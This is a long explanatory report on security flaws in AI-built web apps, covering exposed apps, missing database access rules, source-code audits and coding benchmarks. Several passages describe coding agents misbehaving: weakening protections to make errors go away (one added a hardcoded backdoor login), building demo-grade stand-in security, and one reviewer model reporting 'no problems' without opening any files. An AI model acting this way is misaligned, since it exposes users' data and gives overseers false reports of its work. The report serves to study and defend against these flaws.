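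Claroc first wrote to SpaceXSI on 8 November, reported 22 more staff apps the next day, and published on the 10th. SpaceXSI took down the 24 staff apps. The other open apps stayed online, and Claroc began writing to the affected organisations itself. Two days is very short notice, and Claroc explained how to find the apps while most were still open. A company that wanted only to protect the apps' owners would probably have waited longer.

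### Sign-in that lets everyone in

Claroc also built two apps with invented data to see what access control Grok would write. The first was a contact list that let visitors add records without signing in. The second was a customer list for a sales team of four. Grok gave it a Google sign-in, which looked like proper protection.

KIberblick explains that the app added anyone who signed in with a Google account to the team before checking whether that person was a member. Everybody therefore passed the check, and a stranger could read, change and delete the customer records. Grok's code handled authentication (establishing who somebody is) correctly, but the order of the steps made its authorisation (deciding what that person may do) useless.

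Two apps are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a scan can also miss exposed apps, since an app with a login page may be as open as one without. The four colleagues would have had no reason to suspect a problem, because each could sign in and see the right list.

### How a missing row-level security rule opens a database

A similar mistake can sit in the database instead of the app. Many AI-built apps store their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases and lets a web page talk to them directly. Suppose that the bill tracker used Supabase, and that its maker published the page with the list and added a login. The coding agent has created a table called "bills" in which each row records a payee, an amount and the account of the person who owns it. This is what happens when she opens the page:

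1. Her browser downloads the page's code, which contains the database's address and a public key. Every visitor gets the same key, because it identifies the app and not the person.
2. She signs in, and the browser receives a second, personal token.
3. The page asks the database for the rows in "bills" that belong to her account.
4. If row-level security is on, the database compares each row's owner with the person in the token and returns only the matches.
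5. If row-level security is off, the database returns whatever the page asked for, and she sees exactly the same list.

A stranger can bypass the page by using a browser's built-in tools to copy the address and public key from its code, then sending a separate request for all rows in "bills". The request returns nothing if the rule is in place, but otherwise it returns every household's bills, and if the table also accepts changes from holders of the public key, the stranger can alter or delete them.

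The public key is meant to be public, so hiding it doesn't fix the problem. The fix is a short rule that compares the owner's account in each row with the account making the request. Turning on row-level security without writing any rules is safe but blocks everyone, including the owner. A beginner whose app has stopped working may then ask the AI to remove the error, and one quick way to do that is to add a rule that lets everyone read everything.

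CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws, concerns this fault in apps built with Lovable up to mid-April 2025. According to the entry, insufficient row-level security let people without an account read or write the apps' database tables. Lovable disputes the entry, saying customers are responsible for their own apps' data. An employee of Replit, a Lovable competitor, had checked 1,645 apps from Lovable's public showcase with a colleague, and 170 of them (10.3 percent) had tables open in this way. Showcase apps are not typical and may well be better than average.

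Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had the same fault on a much larger scale. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had said that he didn't write a single line of code for it. In early 2026 researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found the public key to its Supabase database in the code that the site sent to browsers. The key would have been harmless with proper access rules, but these were missing, so the researchers could read private messages, 35,000 email addresses and about 1.5 million tokens that agents used to sign in. Anyone with the tokens could have posted as any agent. Moltbook fixed the problem within hours of hearing about it, but needed several rounds because each table needs its own rules and the first repair covered only some tables.

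A household's private tool can have this flaw too, but it is harder to exploit. If the tracker's page is available only on the home network, a stranger who finds the database's name in an archive still lacks the public key, and Supabase refuses requests without it. The household loses that protection once it publishes the page to use it away from home.

### Counting flaws instead of open apps

Escape, a company that sells automated security tests, looked for flaws as well as open data. According to Shadow AI Watch, Escape scanned 5,600 AI-built apps and reported more than 2,000 high-impact vulnerabilities, 400 exposed secrets such as keys and tokens, and 175 cases of exposed personal data. *5,000 vibe-coded apps just proved shadow AI is the new S3 bucket* dates the scan to October 2025.

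These figures count flaws, and one app can have many, so they are harder to turn into shares of apps. Two thousand vulnerabilities in 5,600 apps come to about 0.36 per app, which could mean one flaw each in about a third of the apps or ten each in 200 of them. The cases of exposed personal data were in at most 3.1 percent of the apps, and in fewer if some apps had more than one case.

| Scan | What the researchers counted | Number | Out of | Share |
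|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedAccess | Assets that looked corporate | About 5,000 | 380,000 public assets | 1.3% |
| RedAccess | Corporate-looking assets with sensitive data | About 2,000 | 5,000 | 40% |
| Claroc | Apps that opened without sign-in | 35,578 | 37,571 live apps | 94.7% |
| Claroc | Open apps with private data | 650 to 800 | 35,578 open apps | 1.8 to 2.2% |
| Escape | Cases of exposed personal data | 175 | 5,600 apps | 3.1% at most |
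| Replit employee and colleague | Apps with open database tables | 170 | 1,645 showcase apps | 10.3% |

The last column doesn't show whether leaks are getting better or worse, because the rows have different denominators and different definitions of a leak. In every row, though, a small share of a very large number is still a lot of apps. If Claroc's estimate is right, a builder less than four months old already hosted several hundred open apps with private data.

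Everyone in the table had something to gain from a high number. Claroc sells security services for AI-built apps and advertises them at the end of its report. RedAccess and Escape also sell security products, and the Replit employee was examining a competitor. These interests call for more caution with figures that depend on the labels "sensitive" and "high-impact", because the companies choose where those categories begin. They are no reason to doubt a simple count such as 35,578, which others could repeat from the same archive.

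### What the platforms have changed

RedAccess told Axios that some of the tools it studied made apps public unless users changed the setting. Defaults now differ between tools. Lovable and Grok default to access by link, but when Claroc used ChatGPT to share a test app, the default was "Only me".

Replit responded to RedAccess mainly with tools for finding problems. Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data* reports that Masad pointed to two recent products, Security Agent and Auto-Protect. On 7 May 2026 the company also announced Security Center 2.0, which identifies risky apps across an account and lets the owner deal with many at once. SOFX notes that Replit did not say whether the tool addresses apps that were already exposed. Security Center is useful to a company with 200 apps and somebody to look after them, but a person who made a holiday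 planner is unlikely to open it.

Meta went furthest, switching off sharing in Muse until further notice. By 12 November SpaceXSI had removed its own staff's apps, but no general change to Grok's sharing settings had been confirmed. Even a new default would normally apply only to apps published afterwards, so the host would also have to close existing apps or write to their owners.

A better default should help, but Claroc's figures can't be used to estimate how much. Most people who publish a game or a landing page want strangers to see it, and would choose "Anyone with the link" even if they had to look for it. So the share of open apps might stay high even if the change protected nearly everyone who needed it. A fair test would look only at apps that hold private data, and compare the share left open among those published in the weeks before and after the default changed. Passive DNS archives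 make this possible because they usually record when each domain name first appeared.

Checks before publication could catch other mistakes. A host can search for passwords in the code it is about to send to browsers, which would have stopped the timesheet app, and it can refuse to publish an app whose tables have no access rules. It also has to check what the rules allow. Lovable introduced a security scan in April 2025, but the people who had found the open tables objected that it only checked whether rules existed, so a rule that lets everyone read everything would have passed.

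The owner of a published app can check for some of these problems without reading code. Popular AI recommends opening the app in a private browser window while signed out, and Claroc advises trying to sign in with an account that nobody invited. The first test would have shown that the holiday planner was open to anyone, and the second would have shown that an uninvited account could see the sales team's customer list. Neither test would detect missing access rules in a database behind a working login page, because a stranger can exploit that flaw without using the page.

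## An audit of the source code of 200 deployed apps

Reading an app's source code can reveal flaws that outside scans miss. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined the code of 200 publicly accessible apps that AI had written almost entirely. AI agents audited the code, and people checked the results. The researchers found at least one exploitable flaw in 182 of the apps, or 91 percent.

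### How the researchers chose the apps

Few people label their apps as vibe-coded, so the researchers searched GitHub for traces of two tools: Claude Code's settings folder and a line naming Lovable as a web page's author. This gave them 74,800 repositories, which are project folders that hold code and its history. They kept those with a description of at least 100 characters, at least 500 lines of code, and between 10 and 5,000 commits (saved sets of changes). They also removed tutorials and examples, which left 38,078.

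They then kept only apps where AI had made the first commit and at least 90 percent of all commits, and had written at least 90 percent of all lines of code. They could check this because AI tools often sign their commits. Of the 9,041 apps that passed, 8,695 were web apps, and 984 of those had a working public address. The researchers drew their 200 at random from these.

The 90 percent rule only tests who wrote the code, so an app would pass even if a careful programmer had Claude Code write everything and then checked each line. Deng and colleagues argue that much human review is unlikely because people built these apps so fast. The median project among the 9,041 has 8,254 lines of code and only about eight days between its first and last commits. Their inference is fair for most of the apps, but the sample probably includes some reviewed software.

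### From 11,150 reports to 1,186 flaws

Each app went through four AI audits. The researchers used two agents, GitHub Copilot (running the model GPT-5.3-Codex) and Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 4.6), and gave each of them two different sets of written security instructions in turn. One set came from OpenAI, and the other is a popular public collection that also uses conventional scanning programs. In each audit, the agent first identified the programming tools used to build the app, then applied checks specific to them.

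The 800 audits produced 11,150 reports, or 56 per app. The researchers reduced them in three steps:

1. With help from AI, they merged reports of the same flaw and dropped flaws that AI had not introduced. This left 2,125 candidates.
2. A validation agent traced whether a visitor's input could reach the faulty code, looked for protections on the way, and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live app. It kept 1,287.
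3. Two of the authors separately read the code and examined the live site. They counted a flaw only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it, which left 1,186.

This count is much stricter than a scanner's. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, ran a fixed set of scanners over 400 AI-generated web apps and got 7,553 findings. He flagged 832 as probably false and did not test whether anyone could exploit the rest. Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, ran one AI scanner on seven small prototypes, and it reported 970 issues, about 139 per prototype. Deng and colleagues confirmed two to four flaws per app in apps of roughly that size.

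To check for missed flaws, two outside security researchers audited 20 of the apps without seeing the AI reports. They found nothing new. From this the paper estimates a miss rate below 15 percent, using a statistical shortcut that divides three by the number of cases without a miss (3 ÷ 20). Because the cases are apps, the 15 percent is an upper limit on the share of apps in which such reviewers would find something new, not on the share of flaws missed.

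### What the flaws were

The authors rated 65.77 percent of the flaws as critical or high in severity, using a method from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance. Among the apps with flaws, the median had six. One of the worst cases was a healthcare provider's platform, where one flaw exposed a large amount of customer information and another would have let a stranger run commands on the server and take it over.

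Three categories make up 60 percent of the flaws, and all three could occur in the bill tracker.

Broken access control was the most common type of flaw, with 339 instances in 64 percent of the apps. Suppose the tracker's maker gives her brother-in-law an account so that he can see the bills for a cottage they share. The page lists only those bills, but the server sends any bill whose number his browser requests, so he can read a hospital bill by changing 118 to 119 in the address.

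The audit found 199 injection flaws, in 54 percent of the apps. An injection flaw lets a program run text from outside as if it were part of its own code. For example, someone could send the household a fake bill with a few lines of JavaScript in the field for the payee's name. If the tracker puts that name on its page without making it harmless, the browser on her phone runs the code, which can copy the whole list and send it elsewhere.

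Authentication failures account for 176 flaws and appear in 51.5 percent of the apps. For example, the tracker's login might accept any password as long as the email address is registered.

A private tool with no accounts and no reachable address has little need for a login or access control, so most flaws in those two categories wouldn't matter unless the tool keeps its data in a hosted database. Injection can harm even a tool that nobody else can reach, because the attack arrives with the data, in this case by email.

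### How the flaws got into the code

For every flaw, two authors studied the code, its history and the comments around it, and each wrote down how the flaw had arisen. They then merged their descriptions into eight failure modes in three classes.

| Class | Failure mode | What happens | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Incomplete change propagation | The agent adds a protection in one place but not everywhere | 110 | 9.3% |
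| Memory | Forgotten obligations | Temporary or unfinished security code goes live | 50 | 4.2% |
| Objective | Demo-oriented design | The agent builds a stand-in that is only good enough to show | 174 | 14.7% |
| Objective | Function-fix side effects | The agent removes an error by weakening a protection | 100 | 8.4% |
| Knowledge | Insecure instructions | The instructions ask for something unsafe and the agent builds it | 9 | 0.8% |
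| Knowledge | Hallucination | The code relies on a technical feature that doesn't exist | 13 | 1.1% |
| Knowledge | Hidden security rules | The code lacks a protection that nobody asked for | 658 | 55.5% |
| Knowledge | User-dependent security | The agent leaves a step to a user who doesn't know about it | 72 | 6.1% |

The memory class has 160 flaws. In one app, the login route looked up the visitor's email address and signed them in without checking a password. A to-do note in the code said to add the check once the database had a field for passwords, but the check was never added. In another app, the agent wrote a check for a valid key and applied it to a new group of functions, but left 11 older ones without it. Ninety percent of the forgotten obligations were rated critical or high, probably because the unfinished part is often the login.

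In the 274 flaws of the objective class, getting the app to work came before making it safe. One app "encrypted" its users' access tokens with base64, an encoding anyone can reverse, and a comment described this as a demo measure. In another, sign-in through Supabase kept failing, so the agent added a second login route with a fixed username and password written into the code. The route let people log in, and it stayed in the app. Pasting error messages back to the AI without comment, as Karpathy does, encourages this kind of repair because the user is asking only for the error to go away.

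The knowledge class is by far the largest, with 752 flaws. In one case of hallucination, the code called an encryption function that doesn't exist. The program's error handling hid the failure, and the app kept storing secrets without effective encryption. In a case of user-dependent security, an app saved backups of its database, and its owner uploaded them to a public GitHub page along with the code. The backups contained users' names, email addresses and scrambled passwords.

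### Why unstated rules cause most of the flaws

Hidden security rules account for more flaws than the other seven modes combined. A person who asks for a program describes what she wants to see, such as a list of bills sorted by due date. Security rules mostly concern things that must not happen, such as a stranger getting the list or a payee's name running as code. She doesn't mention these rules because she doesn't know them or thinks they are too obvious to state. If the agent leaves one out, she sees nothing wrong, so she doesn't ask for a fix. A single missing rule can also affect many parts of a program.

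Xie (2026) similarly argues in *VibeGuard* that people publish things by accident because they tell an AI what to build but rarely what to leave out. Professionals do this too. In March 2026, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that contained about 512,000 lines of the product's own source code because no rule excluded a debugging file from the package.

The 55.5 percent share is less certain than the general pattern. The researchers had the code and its history, but usually not the conversations in which people had asked for the apps. They could identify an insecure instruction only if someone had saved it or a comment referred to it, and they found only nine. Some of the 658 omissions may therefore have resulted from an unsafe request, or from a request for protection that the agent ignored. Even if a third of them belonged in other categories, hidden rules would still be the largest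 category.

The missing rules are well known and much the same from app to app. An agent could apply them without being asked, and the same paper includes a replay experiment that tests which prompts and models make agents more likely to do so.

### How far the results apply to private tools

The bill tracker would have failed almost every selection rule. It isn't on GitHub, it has no written description, and a program made in one sitting may have a single commit or none. The audit covers apps that people documented, worked on for a while and published with their code. The main results were similar for the Claude Code and Lovable groups, so they don't depend on one tool, but both groups were chosen by the same selection rules.

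Small apps had more flaws per line of code than large ones. Those with up to 5,000 lines had 0.85 flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.22 in apps above 20,000 lines. The smallest group has only 15 apps and about 32 flaws, so the difference between its rate and the next group's 0.67 could easily be due to chance. The difference from the largest apps is probably not. Large apps may contain more layout code, where little can go wrong, and AI auditors may also miss more flaws in them.

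The number of flaws in an app matters more to its owner than the number per line, and the small apps averaged fewer, at 2.1 against 12.4. The density figure is also a poor guide to scripts, because most of a script's lines would handle the mailbox, the token or the database, which are only a small part of a typical web app. A 200-line bill tracker would therefore be likely to have more than the 0.17 flaws implied by a rate of 0.85 per 1,000 lines.

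The audit also doesn't show that AI writes less secure code than people do, because it had no human-written apps to compare with. Broken access control affected 64 percent of the audited apps, but only 3.74 percent of applications in the OWASP statistics that the paper includes beside its results. The authors warn against a direct comparison, since the two datasets differ in scope and in how people looked for flaws. Four AI audits with full access to the code may simply find far more flaws than the methods behind OWASP's data.

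*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared code whose comments credit an AI tool with code of similar length in the same language, written in the same project before AI code first appeared there. A scanner gave 10.04 warnings per 1,000 lines for the AI code and 13.56 for the human code. The rates of high-risk warnings were almost equal, at 0.514 and 0.52. In JavaScript, one of the main languages of vibe-coded apps, high-risk warnings were more frequent in the AI code.

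About half of all the warnings concerned unused code, which is rarely dangerous. More importantly, programmers had selected the AI code, edited it and fitted it into their projects. The two studies are therefore compatible, because AI code may be about as safe as human code when a programmer selects and adapts it, and most of the audited apps probably had no such programmer. Neither study measured how much difference the programmer makes. Someone who can't program also faces a different choice, because her alternative to an AI-written tool is a commercial product, a spreadsheet or nothing.

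### Could an automated audit replace a human reviewer?

The audit's figures support automation more strongly than its headline result suggests. After the researchers merged duplicates, the validation agent rejected 838 of the 2,125 candidates, or 39 percent. The two human reviewers rejected only 101 more. Both reviewers accepted 92 percent of the flaws that the agent had passed.

The method also found 95.7 percent of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a website that OWASP built with deliberate flaws for training. All the audits used 2.85 billion tokens (the pieces of text that AI companies bill for) and 128 hours of computing time, or about 14 million tokens and 39 minutes per app. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, auditing one app four times would cost about $14. The human work probably cost more. At ten minutes per candidate, reviewing the 1,287 remaining candidates would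 have taken each reviewer about 215 hours.

Juice Shop is a fairly easy test, though. People have discussed its flaws online for years, so the models may have learned many of them in training, although some became public only after the models were trained. The 95.7 percent also combines the results of four audits, and an amateur would probably run only one.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), engineers at Airbnb, set a harder test in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*. They gave AI reviewers old versions of Airbnb's code with real flaws that the company had since fixed. When the reviewers saw only the change that had introduced a flaw, GPT-5.5 found 52 percent of the flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 found 18 percent. When they started from a list of files and could search the whole codebase, the rates rose to 61 percent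 for GPT-5.5, 71 percent for Sonnet and 37 percent for Opus.

These percentages are rough because they come from single runs on 40 and 49 flaws. The engineers also did not count false alarms. The whole-codebase test is closer to what the owner of a finished tool would ask for. The flaws in such a tool are probably easier to find than Airbnb's, which got into the code despite a professional security team, and newer models should find more of both. But a clean report can mean little. In 12 of the 40 reviews of single changes, Opus reported no problems without opening any files.

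An auditor with a high detection rate can still miss flaws in an app. Among the audited apps that had flaws, the median number was six. If the auditor's misses are independent of each other, its chance of finding all six is 77 percent (0.957⁶) at a detection rate of 95.7 percent, but only 13 percent at a rate of 71 percent. Fixing four or five of the six is still worth doing, but it doesn't make it safe for the owner to add her bank account to the app.

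An auditor that has only the code cannot find some flaws. All three models at Airbnb consistently missed cases where a program disclosed internal data, because nothing in the code marked the data as internal. The maker of a personal tool can fill such gaps, even without being able to read code, by telling the auditor who may see which data.

Another objection is that an AI reviewing its own code may overlook the flaws it introduced. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents can take over from human reviewers, acknowledges this risk. It recommends including models that specialize in security and requiring several independent agents to agree before code is approved. But agents can also agree on a mistake. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes how more than 80 agents, some of them assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously endorsed a supposed flaw in the encryption library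 OpenSSL, which a single practical test disproved. Deng and colleagues' validation agent also tried attacks on the live apps, which may be why the human reviewers rejected so few of its findings.

AI can also reduce false alarms without a live test. In *QASecClaw* (2026), an AI filter cut a conventional scanner's false alarms on a standard set of test programs from 560 to 64, while the share of real flaws found fell by 3.1 percent. This helps amateurs, who can't sort 56 reports into real flaws and false alarms.

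### Audit tools for people who can't read code

App builders now offer some of this auditing to everyone. Lovable runs an automatic scan of 10 to 15 seconds before an app goes online, according to Lovable (2026). The scan checks database rules and settings, and other automatic checks look for packages with known flaws. According to Lovable's documentation, the database check now flags rules that give everyone access. People had criticised the 2025 scan for missing these.

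The automatic checks don't read the app's own code, so they could miss the login route with the unfinished password check. Lovable's advanced checks, which are free and take two to four minutes, do read the code, but the user normally has to start them unless she is on a company plan with scheduled scans. She can also publish despite critical findings unless an administrator has blocked this.

Replit's equivalent is available to all paying users and can take up to 15 minutes. According to Replit's *Agent security scans*, it maps the app's entry points and data flows, identifies likely threats, and combines conventional scanners with an AI's judgement. The company warns that a scan "is not a complete security review". According to Replit's *Security scanner*, lighter checks run while the agent is building, and a setting can block publication when a scan finds a critical flaw.

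These services cover apps on the companies' own platforms. For code kept elsewhere, OpenAI has opened its auditing agent, Codex Security, to subscribers of ChatGPT Pro and its business and education plans. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positives fell by more than half during testing. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security*, the agent examines repositories that the user has connected, commit by commit. It therefore doesn't suit a script that isn't in a repository. Anthropic's similar product also works on repositories and was open only to Enterprise customers at launch, with two smaller plans to follow, according to *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026).

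Someone who makes a private tool can still ask their coding agent to audit it, since the agent can read the files on their computer. Kahn and Hastings chose Claude Code to review their office scripts because they expected amateurs to do the same, but they asked it to look only for "common security vulnerabilities".

A more specific request should work better. Deng and colleagues advise users to request a check of postponed tasks, sign-in and permissions, input handling, and secrets before publishing. Postponed tasks are the easiest to find, because anyone can search for "TODO" without understanding the code. That search would have found the login route that never checked passwords. The agent's repairs need another audit, because 100 of the 1,186 flaws came from removing an error by weakening a protection.

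## Controlled tests of when AI writes insecure code

In controlled tests, researchers give AI systems the same task under different conditions and compare the resulting code. These tests can show whether a different request or a newer model would have prevented flaws like those in the audited apps. The audit couldn't show this because it covered finished apps.

### How a test separates "works" from "safe"

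Each task has a description of what the program should do and two sets of tests that the AI doesn't see. Functional tests check whether the program works in normal use, and security tests check whether it can be attacked. For the bill tracker, a functional test might enter ten ordinary bills and check the list, while a security test might enter a bill with code in the payee's name and check whether the code runs.

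Researchers then report the share of tasks where the program works, and the share where it works and also withstands the attacks. A score for security alone would be misleading, because a program that does nothing passes every security test. "Safe" here means only that the program withstood the attacks written for that task, and there may be only one.

*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of GitHub Copilot, which then mainly completed code that a programmer had begun. About 40 percent of the 1,689 programs Copilot produced were vulnerable.

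### Adding features to real projects

SusVibes, the test that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, takes its tasks from mistakes that programmers really made. The researchers looked through more than 20,000 published repairs of security flaws and built each task in four steps:

1. They went back to the version of the project just before the repair, when the feature worked but had the flaw.
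2. They removed the feature from the code.
3. They had an AI write a request for the missing feature that didn't mention the flaw.
4. They checked that the old, flawed version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and that the repaired version passed both.

The current version has 186 tasks in Python projects that average 236,000 lines. In one task, the agent has to write the function that checks a password in Django, a widely used framework for websites. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a function that worked but ran faster in some cases than in others, and an attacker could use the difference in timing to find out which usernames exist.

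The best agent in the original experiments, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57 percent of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8 percent. The security company Endor Labs runs an extended version with 200 tasks and publishes new models' scores, which have risen a good deal during 2026. The April and February rows below come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the others come from two posts on the company's blog, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026).

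| Agent and model | Published | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | September 2026 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
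| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2026 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |

Newer models finish more tasks, and the last column shows that a larger share of their working solutions are secure. Working solutions from the best models are about three times as likely to be secure as those from Claude Sonnet 4, though more than half still have the flaw. The second September post gives Fable 5.1 a security score of 36.9 percent instead of 37.4, a difference of about one task.

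Endor Labs sells security tools for coding agents, so low scores are good for its business. But it also removes passes that a model seems to have achieved by remembering the published fix, which makes the scores more meaningful. Without that correction, Fable 5.1 would have scored 41.3 percent and Opus 5 46.4 percent. The company tells every agent to follow good security practice, so the scores don't measure how agents perform when a user only asks for a feature.

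Haynes (2026) reports in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that Fable 5.1 produced secure code for about $10 per success. But a company would have to pay people roughly $7,800 to review the whole run, because nobody can tell which solutions are secure without reading all of them.

### Whole backends

BaxBench is closer to how people make private tools than a test that adds a feature to a 236,000-line project, because private tools usually start from nothing. Each task is to write a complete backend, the part of an app that runs on a server and handles its data. The 392 tasks combine 28 scenarios, such as a login service, with different programming tools. The finished programs are then tested with attacks written by security experts.

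Claude Opus 4.5 writes code that is both working and secure for 56.1 percent of tasks on BaxBench's public leaderboard, according to *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026). The rate rises to 68.6 percent when the request names the weaknesses that the attacks target. Farinha also ran the newer Opus 4.7 in Claude Code on all 28 scenarios with each of two programming tools. When the request didn't mention security, the model produced working and secure backends for 16 scenarios (57 percent) with one tool and 18 (64 percent) with the other. These rates are much higher than on SusVibes, where every task is built around a mistake that a human programmer had already made.

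Farinha argues that it is often wrong to conclude from such scores that the model writes insecure code. A model can fail because it can't build a protection or because its instructions didn't include the requirement. To distinguish these causes, he had software select security requirements for each task from a manual he had written, without access to information about which attacks would follow. With these requirements, the share of Opus 4.5's working backends that withstood every attack rose from 65 to 86 percent.

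But fewer backends worked, 21 instead of 26, so the number that were both working and secure hardly changed (18 instead of 17). Some of these failures were due more to the test than to the code. One backend refused the test's password, "pass1", because it was shorter than eight characters, and another wouldn't start with the short secret key that the test supplied. Both refusals would probably benefit a household. Other failures were ordinary bugs, including a check that rejected every valid input. The result supports the argument of the manual's author but doesn't settle it, because he ran the experiment himself, with one attempt at each of 28 scenarios.

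*Specification-Driven Development Benchmark* (2026) reports a similar result on a smaller scale. Backends passed 77.4 percent of its 221 tests when the specification had no explicit security requirements, 81.0 percent with requirements from a standard list, and 83.7 percent with a more elaborate set.

### Which protections models leave out

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of 2026 models. It turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities, in seven programming languages, into three tasks: filling in a function, writing whole files, and rebuilding a large part of the project. The requests never mention security. Six models produced working code for 73.6 to 91.3 percent of the 450 tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 16.4 to 25.1 percent. Claude Fable 5 had the highest security score.

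The researchers took most of the vulnerabilities from a public collection and deliberately chose the hardest ones in it, so these rates don't mean that three quarters of AI-written programs are insecure. Several of the researchers work on Qwen, one of the six models tested. Qwen also helped write the tests, but it ranked in the middle of the six.

The models did best on memory safety, where 34.3 percent of attempts were working and secure. Memory safety depends on local checks that a careful programmer includes anyway, such as making sure that a list has a tenth item before reading it. The share of working, secure attempts was only 0.7 percent for flaws that disclose information to the wrong person and 2.4 percent for server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a program to fetch an address it should never contact, such as another machine on the home network. Preventing these flaws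 depends on a policy that isn't in the code, such as who may see a record. Airbnb's AI reviewers missed disclosures of internal data for the same reason.

In one file-writing task, the agent had to build a feature that imports archives of settings. Kimi-K3 wrote the feature, tested it with 33 checks of its own, and fixed a bug they uncovered. The feature passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because a malicious settings file could make the program create objects chosen by the sender. Two other models used the safe version of the function that reads the file. A similar choice between safe and unsafe functions would arise if the bill tracker opened attachments.

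Wu and colleagues then repeated the test with four of the models and added one sentence to every request, asking for code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Working and secure, no reminder | With the reminder | Change in working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
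| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

A one-sentence security reminder greatly improved the results for three of the four models. This supports Farinha's argument, because the models could evidently build many protections that they had left out. However, the reminder did little for information disclosure and request forgery. A general reminder to be secure doesn't specify, for example, that the brother-in-law may see the cottage's bills but not the hospital's.

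Zhao and colleagues had less success with security hints. Their standard request already contained a general security reminder. When they also told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of flaw to avoid, the share of secure code rose only from 11.8 to 15.1 percent. When they instead asked it to work out the likely risks first, that share rose to 14.5 percent, but the share of working code fell from 57 to 50 percent. The other study may have had better results because it used newer models, which seem better at following a security instruction without breaking the feature. The older study's results also suggest that adding more hints to a general reminder brings smaller gains.

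### Whole apps from a casual request

Companies have also had AI build complete apps and then searched them for flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws*, the security company Theori had AI build new apps from a well-written specification, build others from a casual "just build this" request, and modernise and harden an existing program, Gnuboard7. Theori's automated attack tool, Xint, scanned each result for 30 minutes and reported 434 exploitable flaws, 196 in the new apps and 238 in Gnuboard7.

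SecurityWeek's figure of 196 combines the results from the careful specification and the casual request, so readers can't make the comparison that matters most to an amateur. The number for Gnuboard7 is larger, but Gnuboard7 is a bigger program and SecurityWeek doesn't report how many flaws it had beforehand, so the result doesn't show that asking AI to harden a program makes it worse.

The most common type of flaw, with 93 cases, was a missing limit on how much work a visitor can make the program do, which could crash a server or run up its bill. This matters little for a script that nobody else can reach. Missing checks on who may see which record came second, with 88. Those that let a visitor reach someone else's record made up 11 percent of all flaws in the new apps and 28 percent in Gnuboard7, so these checks may be easier for AI to get right in small programs. Of the 23 critical flaws,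 11 were passwords or keys written into the code or left at a default value. A private tool can easily have that problem, because it needs a key for every service it connects to.

Theori had expected many injection flaws and found hardly any. Tenzai, another security company, got similar results in December 2025, when it had Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Replit and Devin each build the same three apps. The 15 apps had 69 flaws, but none allowed SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a form. The apps mostly lacked protections that nobody had requested, such as a limit on login attempts.

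This seems to conflict with the audit of 200 deployed apps, where injection was the second most common category. The apps in the audit may have come from older models, and that category also includes code that runs in the browser. AI may also have learned to prevent the best-known attacks but not the less familiar ones. In Wu and colleagues' results, about a third of attempts avoided one kind of injection, in which outside text becomes a command to the operating system, but almost none avoided a rarer kind, in which the text becomes part of the program.

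### Replaying 70 flaws under eight conditions

In a second part of their audit, Deng and colleagues started from flaws that got into real vibe-coded apps, which none of the tests above did. They took 70 of the 1,186 confirmed flaws and tested whether an agent would repeat each mistake if the request, the model or the agent's instructions were different.

They drew the 70 flaws at random from those they could replay, in groups that covered seven of the eight failure modes, leaving out hallucination because it is hard to reproduce. For each flaw, they restored the app's code to its state before the mistake and asked an agent for the same feature. A person then judged whether the new code had the same flaw or a similar one. The baseline was a short request in a layperson's words to GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle of three OpenAI models. Each of the other seven conditions changed one thing from the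 baseline. Three attempts per flaw and condition made 70 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs.

| Condition | What changed | Runs in which the flaw returned, out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production-ready | The request asked for code ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Security skill | The agent had a set of security instructions installed | 25 | 11.9% |
| Polished | The request asked for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
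| Self-check | The request told the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Baseline | Nothing | 54 | 25.7% |
| Stronger model | GPT-5.6 Sol replaced Terra | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model | GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Terra | 83 | 39.5% |
| Technical prompt | The request gave detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

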